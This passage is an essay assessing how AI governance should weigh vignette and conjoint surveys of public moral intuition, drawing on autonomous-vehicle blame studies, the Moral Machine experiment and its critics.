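# How much weight AI governance should give to vignette surveys of public moral intuition

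## What a vignette survey measures and how governance could use it

A vignette survey gives people a short written description of a hypothetical case, the vignette, and asks them to judge it. Psychologists have long used the method to study how people assign blame, and some now apply it to cases in which a machine causes harm. Legislators, regulators and AI developers have to decide who is responsible for such harm, often before courts have seen many real cases, and a survey gives them an early, cheap indication of what the public thinks. People disagree about how much the results should count, and much of the disagreement is about what respondents read and what questions they answer.

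In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave American respondents online the following case. Hank is driving at the speed limit in the right-hand lane of a mountain road. Round a bend, he sees a man walking in his lane, and his brakes fail. The left-hand lane is empty, so Hank could swerve and hurt nobody, but he decides to stay in his lane. The car's self-driving software, the "robocar", can override him but decides not to. The car kills the pedestrian.

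The respondent then rates, on a 100-point scale, how blameworthy Hank and the robocar each are and how much each caused the death. The respondent hears no testimony, doesn't deliberate with other jurors, and gives an answer that has no consequences for anyone. Other respondents read versions in which the software drives and Hank can override it, or in which two humans or two programs share control of the car. The researchers compared responses across the versions and concluded that when both drivers make mistakes, people blame the human more than the machine.

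### Varying one feature at a time

In a factorial vignette experiment, the researcher varies features of a case at random and keeps the rest of the text fixed. In an invented example, 200 people read about a hospital scan on which a tumour goes unnoticed. Half of them, chosen at random, are told that a radiologist read the scan, and the other half are told that an AI system did. Everyone rates how much the radiologist or AI system is to blame, from 0 to 100. The average is 60 for the radiologist and 50 for the AI system, so replacing the person with a machine lowers blame by 10 points.

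Whether 10 points is a large difference depends on how much ratings vary within each group. If the standard deviation in each group is 25, the standardised effect size is 10 / 25 = 0.4. If the ratings are also roughly bell-shaped, a randomly picked rating of the radiologist would exceed one of the AI system about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the swap had no effect. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so the effect could be too small to matter or large enough to concern a manufacturer.

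Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the gap must come from the text, but it may not come from the feature the researcher had in mind. "An AI system" may also suggest a company with money behind it, or a machine of doubtful competence, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call this problem aliasing. Their example is a study that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell which change had affected opinion. Researchers can address the problem by measuring the other feature they suspect. Awad and colleagues had respondents rate how competent Hank and the robocar were at driving, to check whether people blamed the machine less because they expected less of it.

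### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment varies many features at once, and respondents usually choose between two options. Marketing researchers developed the method in the early 1970s, while sociologists were developing "factorial surveys" based on much the same idea. In one experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues showed each of 311 people six pairs of invented presidential candidates. The candidates differed in eight features, including religion, income, age and military service, with every value drawn at random. The features can combine into 186,624 different candidates, too many for any survey to test one by one.

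The way out is to average. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in an option's chance of winning the choice when one of its features changes. In symbols:

AMCE = Σ w(r) × [P(chosen | new value, r) − P(chosen | old value, r)]

Here r is one combination of everything else on the screen, including the rival option's features, and w(r) is that combination's weight in the average.

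Suppose respondents choose between two AI tools for sorting emergency patients. In each tool a doctor either checks every decision or does not, and the tool errs in 2% or 4% of cases. Invented results might look like this:

| Error rate | Chosen, with doctor | Chosen, without doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 4% | 50% | 15% | 35 points |

If both error rates are equally common, the AMCE of having a doctor check is the average of 15 and 35, or 25 points. The same table gives an AMCE of 35 points for the lower error rate, so on a common scale accuracy matters more to these respondents than supervision. If nine in ten of the tools being judged have the lower error rate, and the tools they are compared with stay the same, the AMCE of having a doctor check falls to 17 points, even though respondents' views have not changed. The AMCE therefore depends on the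 mix of cases as well as on public opinion. Hainmueller and colleagues advise researchers to think about which mix they want, perhaps the real-world one.

An AMCE also averages over people. In a design like this one, an effect of 25 points could mean that half the respondents always pick the tool with a doctor and the other half ignore whether there is one, or that everyone slightly prefers the tool with a doctor. A regulator might treat these two cases differently. The same caution applies to the Moral Machine, the best-known conjoint study of machine ethics, which gathered some 40 million choices online about whom a self-driving car should spare.

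### Six different questions

Researchers often file all their questions under "moral judgment". For governance they are not interchangeable.

| Subject | A question about Hank and the robocar |
|---|---|
| Wrongness | How wrong was Hank's decision to stay in the lane? |
| Blame | How much blame does the robocar deserve? |
| Causation | How far did the robocar cause the death? |
| Punishment | What penalty, if any, should Hank receive? |
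| Payment | Who should compensate the pedestrian's family? |
| Permission | Should the law allow software that can override a driver? |

The evidence that people answer some of these questions differently goes back to Cushman (2008), *Crime and punishment*. Cushman starts with two friends who drive home drunk. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a girl playing in the snow and faces at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, yet equal sentences also seem wrong. Cushman wrote vignettes such as one about Jenny, a sculpture student welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would, and whether the burn happened. One group of 160 people rated wrongness and another 160 rated blame. The outcome explained 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings and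 22% in blame ratings. Belief explained the most in both, at 62% and 50%. In further experiments, judgments of permissibility followed the same pattern as wrongness, and judgments of punishment followed the same pattern as blame.

Not every study finds such a clean split. *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field (Malle, 2021), lists several in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were nearly the same. Malle suspects this is because the studies asked every question about an act already done and on the same sort of scale, which may lead people to read one question as another. This suspicion is reasonable, though Malle says a full comparison would be better than speculation. Some direct evidence supports it. When respondents considered a dilemma in which a person could save several lives by sacrificing one, 65% called the act permissible beforehand. Among those who learned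 that the person had gone ahead, 49% called it wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible".

In the Hank studies, the researchers pooled ratings of blame and causation because the two did not differ significantly, so the blame they report is partly a judgment about causation. In the later journal version, Awad and Levine (2020) concede that they do not know what people mean by blaming a robocar. Respondents may want the company punished, or they may blame the car only in the sense that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes.

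Payment is even further removed from blame, because legal rules determine how fault translates into compensation. In figures from a mock-juror study by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a victim loses $100,000, and jurors assign 1% of the fault to the victim, 1% to a rich defendant and 98% to a poor one. Comparative fault reduces compensation by the victim's own share, leaving $99,000. With the same division of fault, the rich defendant pays $1,000 if each defendant owes only its own share, but the victim may collect the whole $99,000 from it under joint and several liability. Strict liability does not require fault. In *Mental states*, a review, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) find that the weight given to what a person knew or intended varies between liability regimes, as it does between wrongness, blame and punishment. Respondents seem to understand some of this. Nguyen and colleagues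 cite work by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

Deciding whether to permit robocars means choosing a rule for future cases, so someone could blame the robocar heavily for this death and still want such cars on the road if they kill fewer people overall.

### What goes into a blame judgment

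*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the main theory of what a blame rating contains, the path model, in which people reach blame through a series of questions in a fixed order. An observer notices that an event broke a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame. If one did, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and a good enough reason removes most of the blame. For an unintentional act, the observer asks whether the agent had both an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. If the agent had both, blame for the accident can be substantial.

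Malle and colleagues tie this structure to blame's social role. Accusing someone can do harm, so other people demand grounds for it. A person can call an act wrong without being able to say why, but can hardly say that someone deserves blame without giving a reason. The reasons people give, such as "she knew" or "he could have stopped it", are the items on the path. These items resemble what a negligence case has to establish, and Nguyen and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions for their mock jurors.

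The vignette looks odd under the model because Hank sees the pedestrian and the empty lane, then decides to stay in his lane. Read literally, that is an intentional act with no reason given, and the same goes for the robocar. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, which the researchers compare with their cases, Tesla reported that neither the driver nor the Autopilot software had detected a white trailer against a bright sky. An observer of that crash would follow the model's branch for unintentional acts and ask what each of them should and could have detected. Blame ratings from one branch may not carry over to the other.

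The psychologist Mark Alicke argues for the reverse order, in which people first react to how bad an event is and then find causes and motives to fit. Malle considers the evidence for this indirect, but grants that judging what someone "could have done" leaves plenty of room for bias. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame and causal judgment may influence each other. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, point to possible exceptions to standard models. The disagreement matters for policy because a blame rating sums up beliefs about causes and precautions that a court or regulator could check if people mostly follow the path, but records how upsetting the story was if they mostly rationalise. Cushman's figures suggest some of each, since belief counted for more than twice as much as outcome, but an outcome outside Jenny's control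 still changed blame a good deal.

### Polls and deliberative panels

An opinion poll asks people directly for their position on a policy and measures the share who hold each one. A vignette experiment measures how responses differ between versions of a case, and respondents often do not know what the other versions were. The two methods can give conflicting results. The psychologists Bigman and Gray asked whether self-driving cars should kill children to save elderly people, do the reverse, or treat both equally. The Moral Machine did not offer the option of equal treatment. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defend their conjoint design because it weighs priorities against one another, but they accept that respondents could not state outright that age should not count.

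A poll's accuracy also depends on its sample, whereas random assignment lets an experimenter learn something even from volunteers. Whether the same gap would appear in the wider population is a question of external validity, which researchers can test by running the experiment on a representative sample. Awad and Levine did this by repeating their experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans.

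Organisers of a deliberative panel recruit a small group, often by lottery, brief its members, let them question experts and have them debate one another before they make recommendations. The resulting views are considered, but they come from few people and depend on the briefing. A vignette respondent, by contrast, hears no objections and may never have thought about the subject.

### Three uses, three decisions

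Suppose the Hank finding is correct, and people blame the driver more than the software when both fail. A government could use that finding in three ways.

Governance could treat the survey finding as a forecast. Awad and Levine do this when they ask what safety standards would emerge if juries set them, and what liability carmakers should expect. This use requires a record of survey answers matching later verdicts, protests or purchases, but it doesn't depend on whether the respondents are right.

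Governance could treat the finding as information about legitimacy, meaning which rules people would accept as having a rightful claim on them. For that use, the answers should come from the people who will live under the rule, and they should stay much the same when the wording changes or when respondents learn the rule's downsides. Even such answers would not fully measure legitimacy, because people can accept a rule they would not have chosen if they think the procedure was fair. Ratings of Hank provide little evidence about this kind of acceptance.

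Policymakers could also treat the finding as evidence of what is right. They would reason that because most people think the driver deserves more blame, the driver probably does. This inference needs a reason to believe that respondents are picking up on something morally relevant rather than all making the same mistake. Predictive success doesn't provide that reason, because prejudices can be predictable too.

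These uses can lead to opposite policies. Awad and Levine expect juries to be biased towards absolving carmakers, and suggest federal safety standards as a correction. They use the public's answers to predict verdicts but reject them as a guide to what the verdicts should be. Someone who took the same ratings as evidence of what drivers deserve would see no bias for federal standards to correct.

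The choice of how to use a survey arises in three kinds of decision, including those about liability rules and deployment norms. Liability rules determine who pays after harm. In jury systems, members of the public help apply these rules, which makes forecasts of public judgment unusually relevant. Deployment norms are rules or standards on whether, where and under what conditions an AI system may operate, such as whether software may overrule a driver. They tend to need public acceptance.

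Alignment targets are the values, preferences or principles that an AI system learns to follow. When survey answers are used this way, they most easily go from describing what people think to setting the standard for what a system should do. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, computed nine AMCEs for each of 75 language model configurations and measured how far each set lay from the human averages in the Moral Machine. Takemoto accepts that such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, yet calls a shorter distance better alignment. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's creators, Awad and colleagues, had described the more modest purpose of anticipating how the public would feel about the choices programmed into cars, so that the deaths that do occur would not be of a kind that offends people and derails the industry.

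## The case for giving public judgments direct weight

The team that built the Moral Machine has made the best-developed case for letting public judgments count in machine ethics. The team includes Edmond Awad and Iyad Rahwan, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff. They argue that somebody has to choose how machines behave when harm is unavoidable, that people can refuse machines whose choices they dislike, and that an online survey can reach far more people than an expert committee can. They mostly ask policymakers to make modest use of the answers, though they go further in a few sentences.

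### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions made on a website between June 2016 and December 2017 by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers put the site online as a "serious game", first in English and later in ten languages, and the media covered it. People took part because they wanted to play, not because they had been selected for a sample.

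Every dilemma involved a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 possible characters that included a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Visitors saw the dilemma as a picture and could click for a written description.

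A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six features of the potential victims (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each feature, and the other was entirely random. The software also varied three features of the situation: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Even without the random dilemma, this design allows about 26 million different cases.

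The largest effects were preferences for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Each age dilemma forced a choice between a younger group and an older one, so this means visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The smallest effect, at 0.06, was a preference for letting the car stay on course, which visitors chose 53% of the time. The next smallest was a preference for pedestrians over passengers. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally over jaywalkers, women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. When the researchers ranked characters by how often visitors spared them on their own, babies ranked highest and criminals ranked below dogs.

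The age figure depends partly on how the researchers paired the groups. In the paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that if half the dilemmas had set similar groups against each other, such as young people against young people, the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would have halved, while the effect of number would have stayed the same. Number would then have counted at least twice as much as age.

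About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. Splitting them by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. For instance, both men and women preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

Responses differed more between countries. The researchers computed the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and a clustering algorithm sorted the countries into three groups. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its visitors had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. Its visitors had a stronger preference for sparing the young and women, and a weaker one for sparing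 humans over pets. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and visitors from more unequal countries gave more weight to social status. These patterns make it unlikely that visitors clicked at random, but they don't show that the visitors were representative of their countries.

Visitors to the Moral Machine site clearly differed from the general public in some respects. Among those who gave their details, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. For the United States, Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to match census figures on age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers. The check is valid only if, for example, older women who sought out the site think like those who never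 visited it, and the researchers ran it for only one country. Critics have other objections, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, got very different results after changing the task.

### Somebody has to choose

Although few cars will ever have to choose between two groups of pedestrians after their brakes fail, *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary driving involves smaller versions of the same choice. In its example, a car is in a middle lane between a truck and a cyclist. The more room the car gives the cyclist, the closer it drives to the truck, so its position shifts a little risk from one person to another, and over millions of miles those shifts determine who dies.

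In their invented example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One self-driving program would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, so a manufacturer that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either. It will still ship one of them, and the choice matters a good deal to cyclists.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* that the same sort of choice arises in software that matches kidney donors with patients. Before 2016, one scoring rule gave a patient 2 points for being 17 and 3 for being at the donor's own transplant centre. Another gave 100 points for being 17 and 25 for being at the same centre. Laypeople can understand this disagreement without a hypothetical about runaway cars, and it affects who gets a kidney.

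The team thinks choices like these are too important to leave to engineers or ethicists alone. Experts may also fail to settle them. For example, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but it also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The team considers these two positions contradictory and hard for a carmaker to follow.

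Awad and colleagues think the answers visitors give to the Moral Machine are the right ones to collect, even though nobody in a real crash would deliberate that way. A human driver acts on reflex, but a programmer has time, so a car can do what people endorse on reflection instead of what they would do in a panic. This is a fair defense of using the answers to decide what the car should do, but it doesn't help if the purpose is to predict how people will behave.

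The argument from unavoidable choice establishes that these decisions are partly moral and that somebody is already making them, but it leaves open how the public should take part. A legislature or a deliberative panel could also speak for the public, and either could look at the actual options. Surveys also work badly for some trade-offs. Bonnefon and colleagues discuss the risk scores that American courts use for defendants. If one group reoffends more often than another, a score can't both indicate the same risk in each group and make the same rate of errors in each. The researchers know of no one-sentence dilemma that would put this to the public, and they suspect that trade-offs of this kind most need study.

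### The ethical opt-out

Bonnefon and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that people may refuse to use machines whose ethics they dislike, which they call the Ethical Opt-Out. If ethicists agreed that the best rule for self-driving cars sometimes sacrifices passengers, but buyers found this repellent and kept driving themselves, the cars would prevent no crashes, including the great majority that involve no dilemma. A machine's total benefit is roughly the number of people who use it multiplied by the good it does per user, so a better rule can reduce that benefit if it drives away enough users.

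People who dislike how an algorithm ranks patients can refuse to register as organ donors, and American voters can elect judges who promise not to use risk scores. The argument is weaker where an employer, a hospital or a government agency decides on a person's behalf, because that person can't easily opt out. It is also weaker for pedestrians, who share the road with self-driving cars whether or not they buy one. They have to opt out through politics, and the Moral Machine paper accordingly refers to people's willingness to tolerate the cars on the roads as well as to buy them.

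If unpopular ethics drive people away, asking about them in public might do so too. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this on 264 Americans who had never heard of the dilemmas. Half read three of them before answering questions about self-driving cars, and the other half answered first. Reading the dilemmas had no detectable effect on how safe people thought the cars were or on whether they would buy one. The evidence on excitement was less clear. The group that read the dilemmas first was somewhat less excited about the cars, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

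None of this obliges a regulator to give the public what it wants. The paper takes no position on whether to accommodate people's preferences or persuade people to drop them, but it argues that a regulator needs to know those preferences either way.

### Approving of a car and buying it

The opt-out argument rests largely on an earlier study, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). The researchers ran six online surveys in 2015, recruiting just over 1,900 Americans in total through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paying them 25 cents each.

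In the first survey, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and in the second survey only 23% approved of it when it would save one. The third survey asked people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers.

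The fourth survey measured the same gap by having people divide 100 points among programs. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 as a program for the respondent's own car.

Bonnefon and colleagues recognise this as a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person does better by not cooperating. Governments often respond by making cooperation compulsory, as when they require vaccination before school. Respondents disliked that solution. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

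Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that, by delaying a safer technology, regulation might cause more deaths than it prevents. As a rough calculation, if the ratings of 59 and 21 were purchase rates, each regulated car would have to prevent 2.8 times as many deaths as an unregulated one to do as much good overall. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Even a car that eliminated all accidents would prevent only 1.1 times as many, so no improvement in its ethics could make up for the lost sales.

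But the ratings measure stated willingness to buy, not actual purchases. Respondents were imagining a product they could not yet buy, minutes after reading about it killing them, and the survey mentioned neither price nor convenience. The authors caution that the gap reflects opinion at the very start of a new public issue and may not last. The study is decent evidence that people's moral approval and their stated willingness to buy differ, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how many sales a particular rule would prevent.

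The study also complicates any appeal to "the public's preference", because the same people wanted cars that minimise deaths when they thought as citizens, and a car that would protect them when they thought as customers. If a government follows the first preference, it may find that nobody buys the cars, and if it follows the second, the roads will fill with cars that most people consider less moral. Surveying more people would not resolve this conflict, because each person holds both preferences.

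The two preferences also call for different surveys. Moral Machine players judge what a car should do without choosing one to buy or ride in, so the survey measures something close to the citizens' preference. The opt-out argument, at least as it applies to sales, depends on the customers' preference. Players leaned slightly towards sparing pedestrians over passengers, so a manufacturer that followed their answers would move towards the design that the 2015 respondents were reluctant to buy. The Moral Machine data are more relevant to political refusal, such as the public anger that might follow a crash.

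### Reach

Expert committees are small, and the usual ways of consulting everyone else have gaps. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an essay in the online magazine Behavioral Scientist, describes them. Telephone and face-to-face polls miss people who won't take part, and they are expensive to scale up. Anyone may comment on a rule proposed by an American federal agency, but mostly the people with a stake in it know that they can, and the drafts are often highly technical. A website that people enjoy using costs little per visitor, and randomising what visitors see can also reveal which features of a vignette influence their answers.

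The Moral Machine collected enough answers to test nine features at once and compare 130 countries. Awad and colleagues judge that doing this with representative samples in every country would be nearly impossible. They think the comparison can help governments decide whether to adopt another country's rules. For example, a government in Asia that is thinking of copying German guidelines can learn beforehand that its citizens may see the matter differently, and then survey a representative sample of its own.

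The sample was large but not representative. The standard error on the age effect is 0.0008, so random variation in who visited the site hardly matters, and nearly all the remaining doubt concerns people who never visited. The paper's best defence of its sample is that visitors resemble the likely early buyers of self-driving cars. This supports the opt-out argument reasonably well, since those buyers' refusal would do the most harm at the start. It gives much less support to the claim that the survey reflects society's views, because pedestrians include many people who are neither young nor male nor fond of technology.

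### How much the authors ask for

In the magazine essay, the team wants crowdsourced ethics to play a "modest yet valuable" role. It rejects the idea that what is popular is always right and doesn't want Moral Machine answers turned directly into policy or coded into cars. Awad and colleagues likewise want ethical trade-offs regulated by policy experts "rather than resolved by referendum". The Nature paper warns policymakers not to treat its data as the final word.

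Within those limits, Awad and colleagues describe a few ways experts could use the answers. The least demanding is to prepare for public backlash. The German commission prohibited any distinction between victims by age, which clashes with the strong preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues say that a government taking this line must be ready to explain it and to face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they don't say that the commission should have given way. Experts could also use the answers to judge which of several defensible policies would be most widely acceptable. And when experts are deadlocked, they could let public preferences break the tie. Only this last use would let the survey itself determine the content of a rule, so it is the clearest case of direct weight among their proposals.

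Some passages are less restrained. The Nature paper calls the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young possible "building blocks" of machine ethics, but immediately offers a weaker alternative, that they are topics policymakers should consider. Near the end, it expresses the hope that a community can decide what it believes is right and wrong and then ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Read alone, that sentence suggests support for machines that obey public opinion. The researchers' later, more detailed statements point the other way and are a fairer guide to their position.

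The team's arguments don't establish the stronger claim that machines should do whatever most respondents prefer. The opt-out argument uses the answers to predict refusal, and the argument from unavoidable choice is about who is entitled to a say. Neither gives a reason to think the majority is right. Some researchers have moved closer to the stronger claim by training voting systems on Moral Machine data, but the Moral Machine's creators state in their supplement that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others, or cars that discriminate on the grounds they tested. A machine that followed the majority would do both, sparing executives before homeless people.

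Giving public judgments direct weight would also require deciding whose majority to follow. Awad and colleagues found that respondents from unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. They suggest this may be because richer people, who are more likely to buy driverless cars early, are over-represented among respondents from those countries. They warn that cars there could end up protecting their wealthy owners at everyone else's expense.

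## The case for giving them almost none

The Moral Machine's creators mostly want policymakers to know what the public thinks, so a critic who shows only that the public shouldn't dictate the rules isn't disagreeing with them. De Freitas and colleagues (2020) do disagree, arguing in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that crash dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and that nobody should use them even to inform engineering or policy. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) are nearly as blunt in the title of their letter to Nature, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

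### One collision and a rule for thousands

Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, thinks the experiment guarantees wrong answers because visitors to the site judge a single collision, while a manufacturer writes a rule that all its cars will follow. Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", and a choice that seems fine once can be terrible as a policy.

An example from Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, puts numbers on this. An automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in choosing the certain rescue, and it would be no surprise if most survey respondents chose it too. But the centre's designer has to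 settle the choice for every such emergency at once:

| Emergencies | Saved by always choosing the certain rescue | Saved on average by always taking the chance | Probability that taking the chance saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Across 100 emergencies, attempting the risky rescue each time saves fewer people only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, which is very unlikely. A designer who copied the respondents' choice would almost certainly save fewer people, 50 fewer on average. This assumes that the emergencies are independent. If one software fault could make all the risky rescues fail together, the risk would not average out.

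Thoma doesn't conclude that the designer's perspective should always take priority. If a machine stands in for one user, as a car arguably does, there is a case for letting it be as cautious as that user could reasonably be.

Jaques's examples show what could happen if majority preferences became rules, and they don't depend on probabilities. Moral Machine visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, but a car programmed to follow the majority would spare it every time. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park under that rule, where children run about safely and older people can no longer risk going shopping. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the street, sensible pedestrians would walk in the street, but a rule against protecting jaywalkers would in effect punish jaywalking with death.

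The car park example is exaggerated. The rule would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting somebody, which should be rare at walking pace, so the extra risk to an older shopper might be tiny. Still, the same people would bear that risk every time, and the Moral Machine site did not show visitors this pattern. Visitors also could not choose the measures Jaques would try first, such as guardrails, better-placed crossings and clear sightlines, or perhaps a random choice in the collisions that remain.

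The best reply is to ask people about the rule itself. Thoma suggests finding out what people think, on reflection, about the combined results of many decisions, and Jaques hopes to build a game around such questions that is as engaging as the Moral Machine. Jaques's argument therefore seriously weakens any attempt to infer a rule from judgments of single collisions, but it is not an argument against consulting the public.

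### Certain deaths and probable ones

The Moral Machine assumes that a car can identify with certainty who is in front of it and who will die. Awad and colleagues concede that both assumptions are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project tractable. A real car may be unable to tell whether it is approaching a child or a small adult, or to predict whether a swerve would work. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* suggests that such a car would most likely be modeled as a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the system never observes the true state of the road and acts on probabilities it updates from sensor data.

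The Moral Machine results show how often visitors favoured the young but not how strongly each visitor did. An essay in The Conversation, published when the results came out, explains why this matters. Suppose a car must choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. The expected harms are equal if the child's death is five times as bad as the pensioner's, since 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. Someone who thinks it twice as bad should therefore put the child at risk, and someone who thinks it ten times as bad should put the pensioner at risk. In the Moral Machine, where either choice means a certain death, these two people would click on the same picture. Philosophers are still discussing the problem, for example in Schuessler's *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment* (2024).

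Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, offers the most careful reply. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, the car should take the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility of *a* = Σ cr(ω) × u(*a*, ω)

Here ω is a possible state of the world (such as the pedestrian stepping out), cr(ω) is the probability the car assigns to that state, and u(*a*, ω) is the moral value of the outcome. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers that dilemmas with known outcomes were meant only to help determine u. The car still needs probabilities from elsewhere, but calculating expected utility is pointless until someone has decided what has utility.

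This is right but incomplete. The formula depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and a choice between two certain deaths shows only which one the respondent prefers. Researchers could estimate the difference better by varying the probabilities until respondents change their minds. Even then, the rescue example suggests that many people would not want to maximise expected utility in a single case, and researchers cannot detect that with a survey in which every outcome is certain.

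### What an unrealistic case can do

Defenders also compare dilemmas to laboratory experiments, which are artificial on purpose. The Moral Machine team argues that a realistic crash has so many features that nobody could tell which of them influenced a respondent's answer. Keeling compares dilemmas to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The law applies exactly only to a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law describes real gases well in a broad range of conditions.

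Keeling uses a contrived case against De Freitas and colleagues, who wrote in an earlier version of their paper that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the crowd will die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, who will die instead. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something else must matter, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die. The case shows that engineers can't avoid moral questions by promising to minimise harm. It is less effective against De Freitas and colleagues, because calling harm avoidance the main goal doesn't commit them to the view that nothing else matters.

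The defence also justifies less than the Moral Machine's supporters need. Keeling uses dilemmas to test principles, which takes one convincing counterexample, with reasons, rather than 40 million survey responses. He accepts that there is a decisive objection to using such cases as crash instructions for a car, partly because the car won't have the information the instructions require. People trust the ideal gas law because physicists have measured how far real gases depart from it. Survey researchers would need a comparable check on how far judgments about idealised crashes carry over to realistic ones.

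Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe a defence that suits surveys better. A single reaction to a strange case may be worth little, but if many people react differently to two nearly identical cases, the difference needs explaining, however strange the cases are. Paulo et al. think the Moral Machine could in principle use this defence, perhaps after small design changes. Other researchers have instead tried to make the cases less strange. *Goodness behind a wheel*, for example, studies moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations.

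### Preferences that the law rules out

In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) denies that public agreement can give anyone permission to program a car to spare some people and condemn others. Two English cases support this view. In 1884, judges rejected necessity as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to stay alive. In 2000, judges let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, but only after long argument, and Harris notes that they confined the ruling to that case. Courts take great care in deciding whether innocent people may be killed, and Harris finds it naive to decide this in advance with a survey website.

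Paulo and colleagues reply that in a democracy the public's preferences are a proper reason to change the law. They add that legal systems disagree. German law, as they read it, would treat the sailors' act as illegal but excusable, and would not punish them. Their best answer is that the sailors were individuals in an emergency, whereas a rule for cars is general and the people who write it have time to think. Jaques used the same distinction against the Moral Machine, and here it weakens the legal precedents that Harris relies on.

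Paulo and colleagues accept part of the objection. They agree that a majority can't pass laws that violate constitutional rights, and that a vote is suspect when a majority decides against an identifiable minority. In their example, 70% of a population is elderly and votes that cars should save the elderly.

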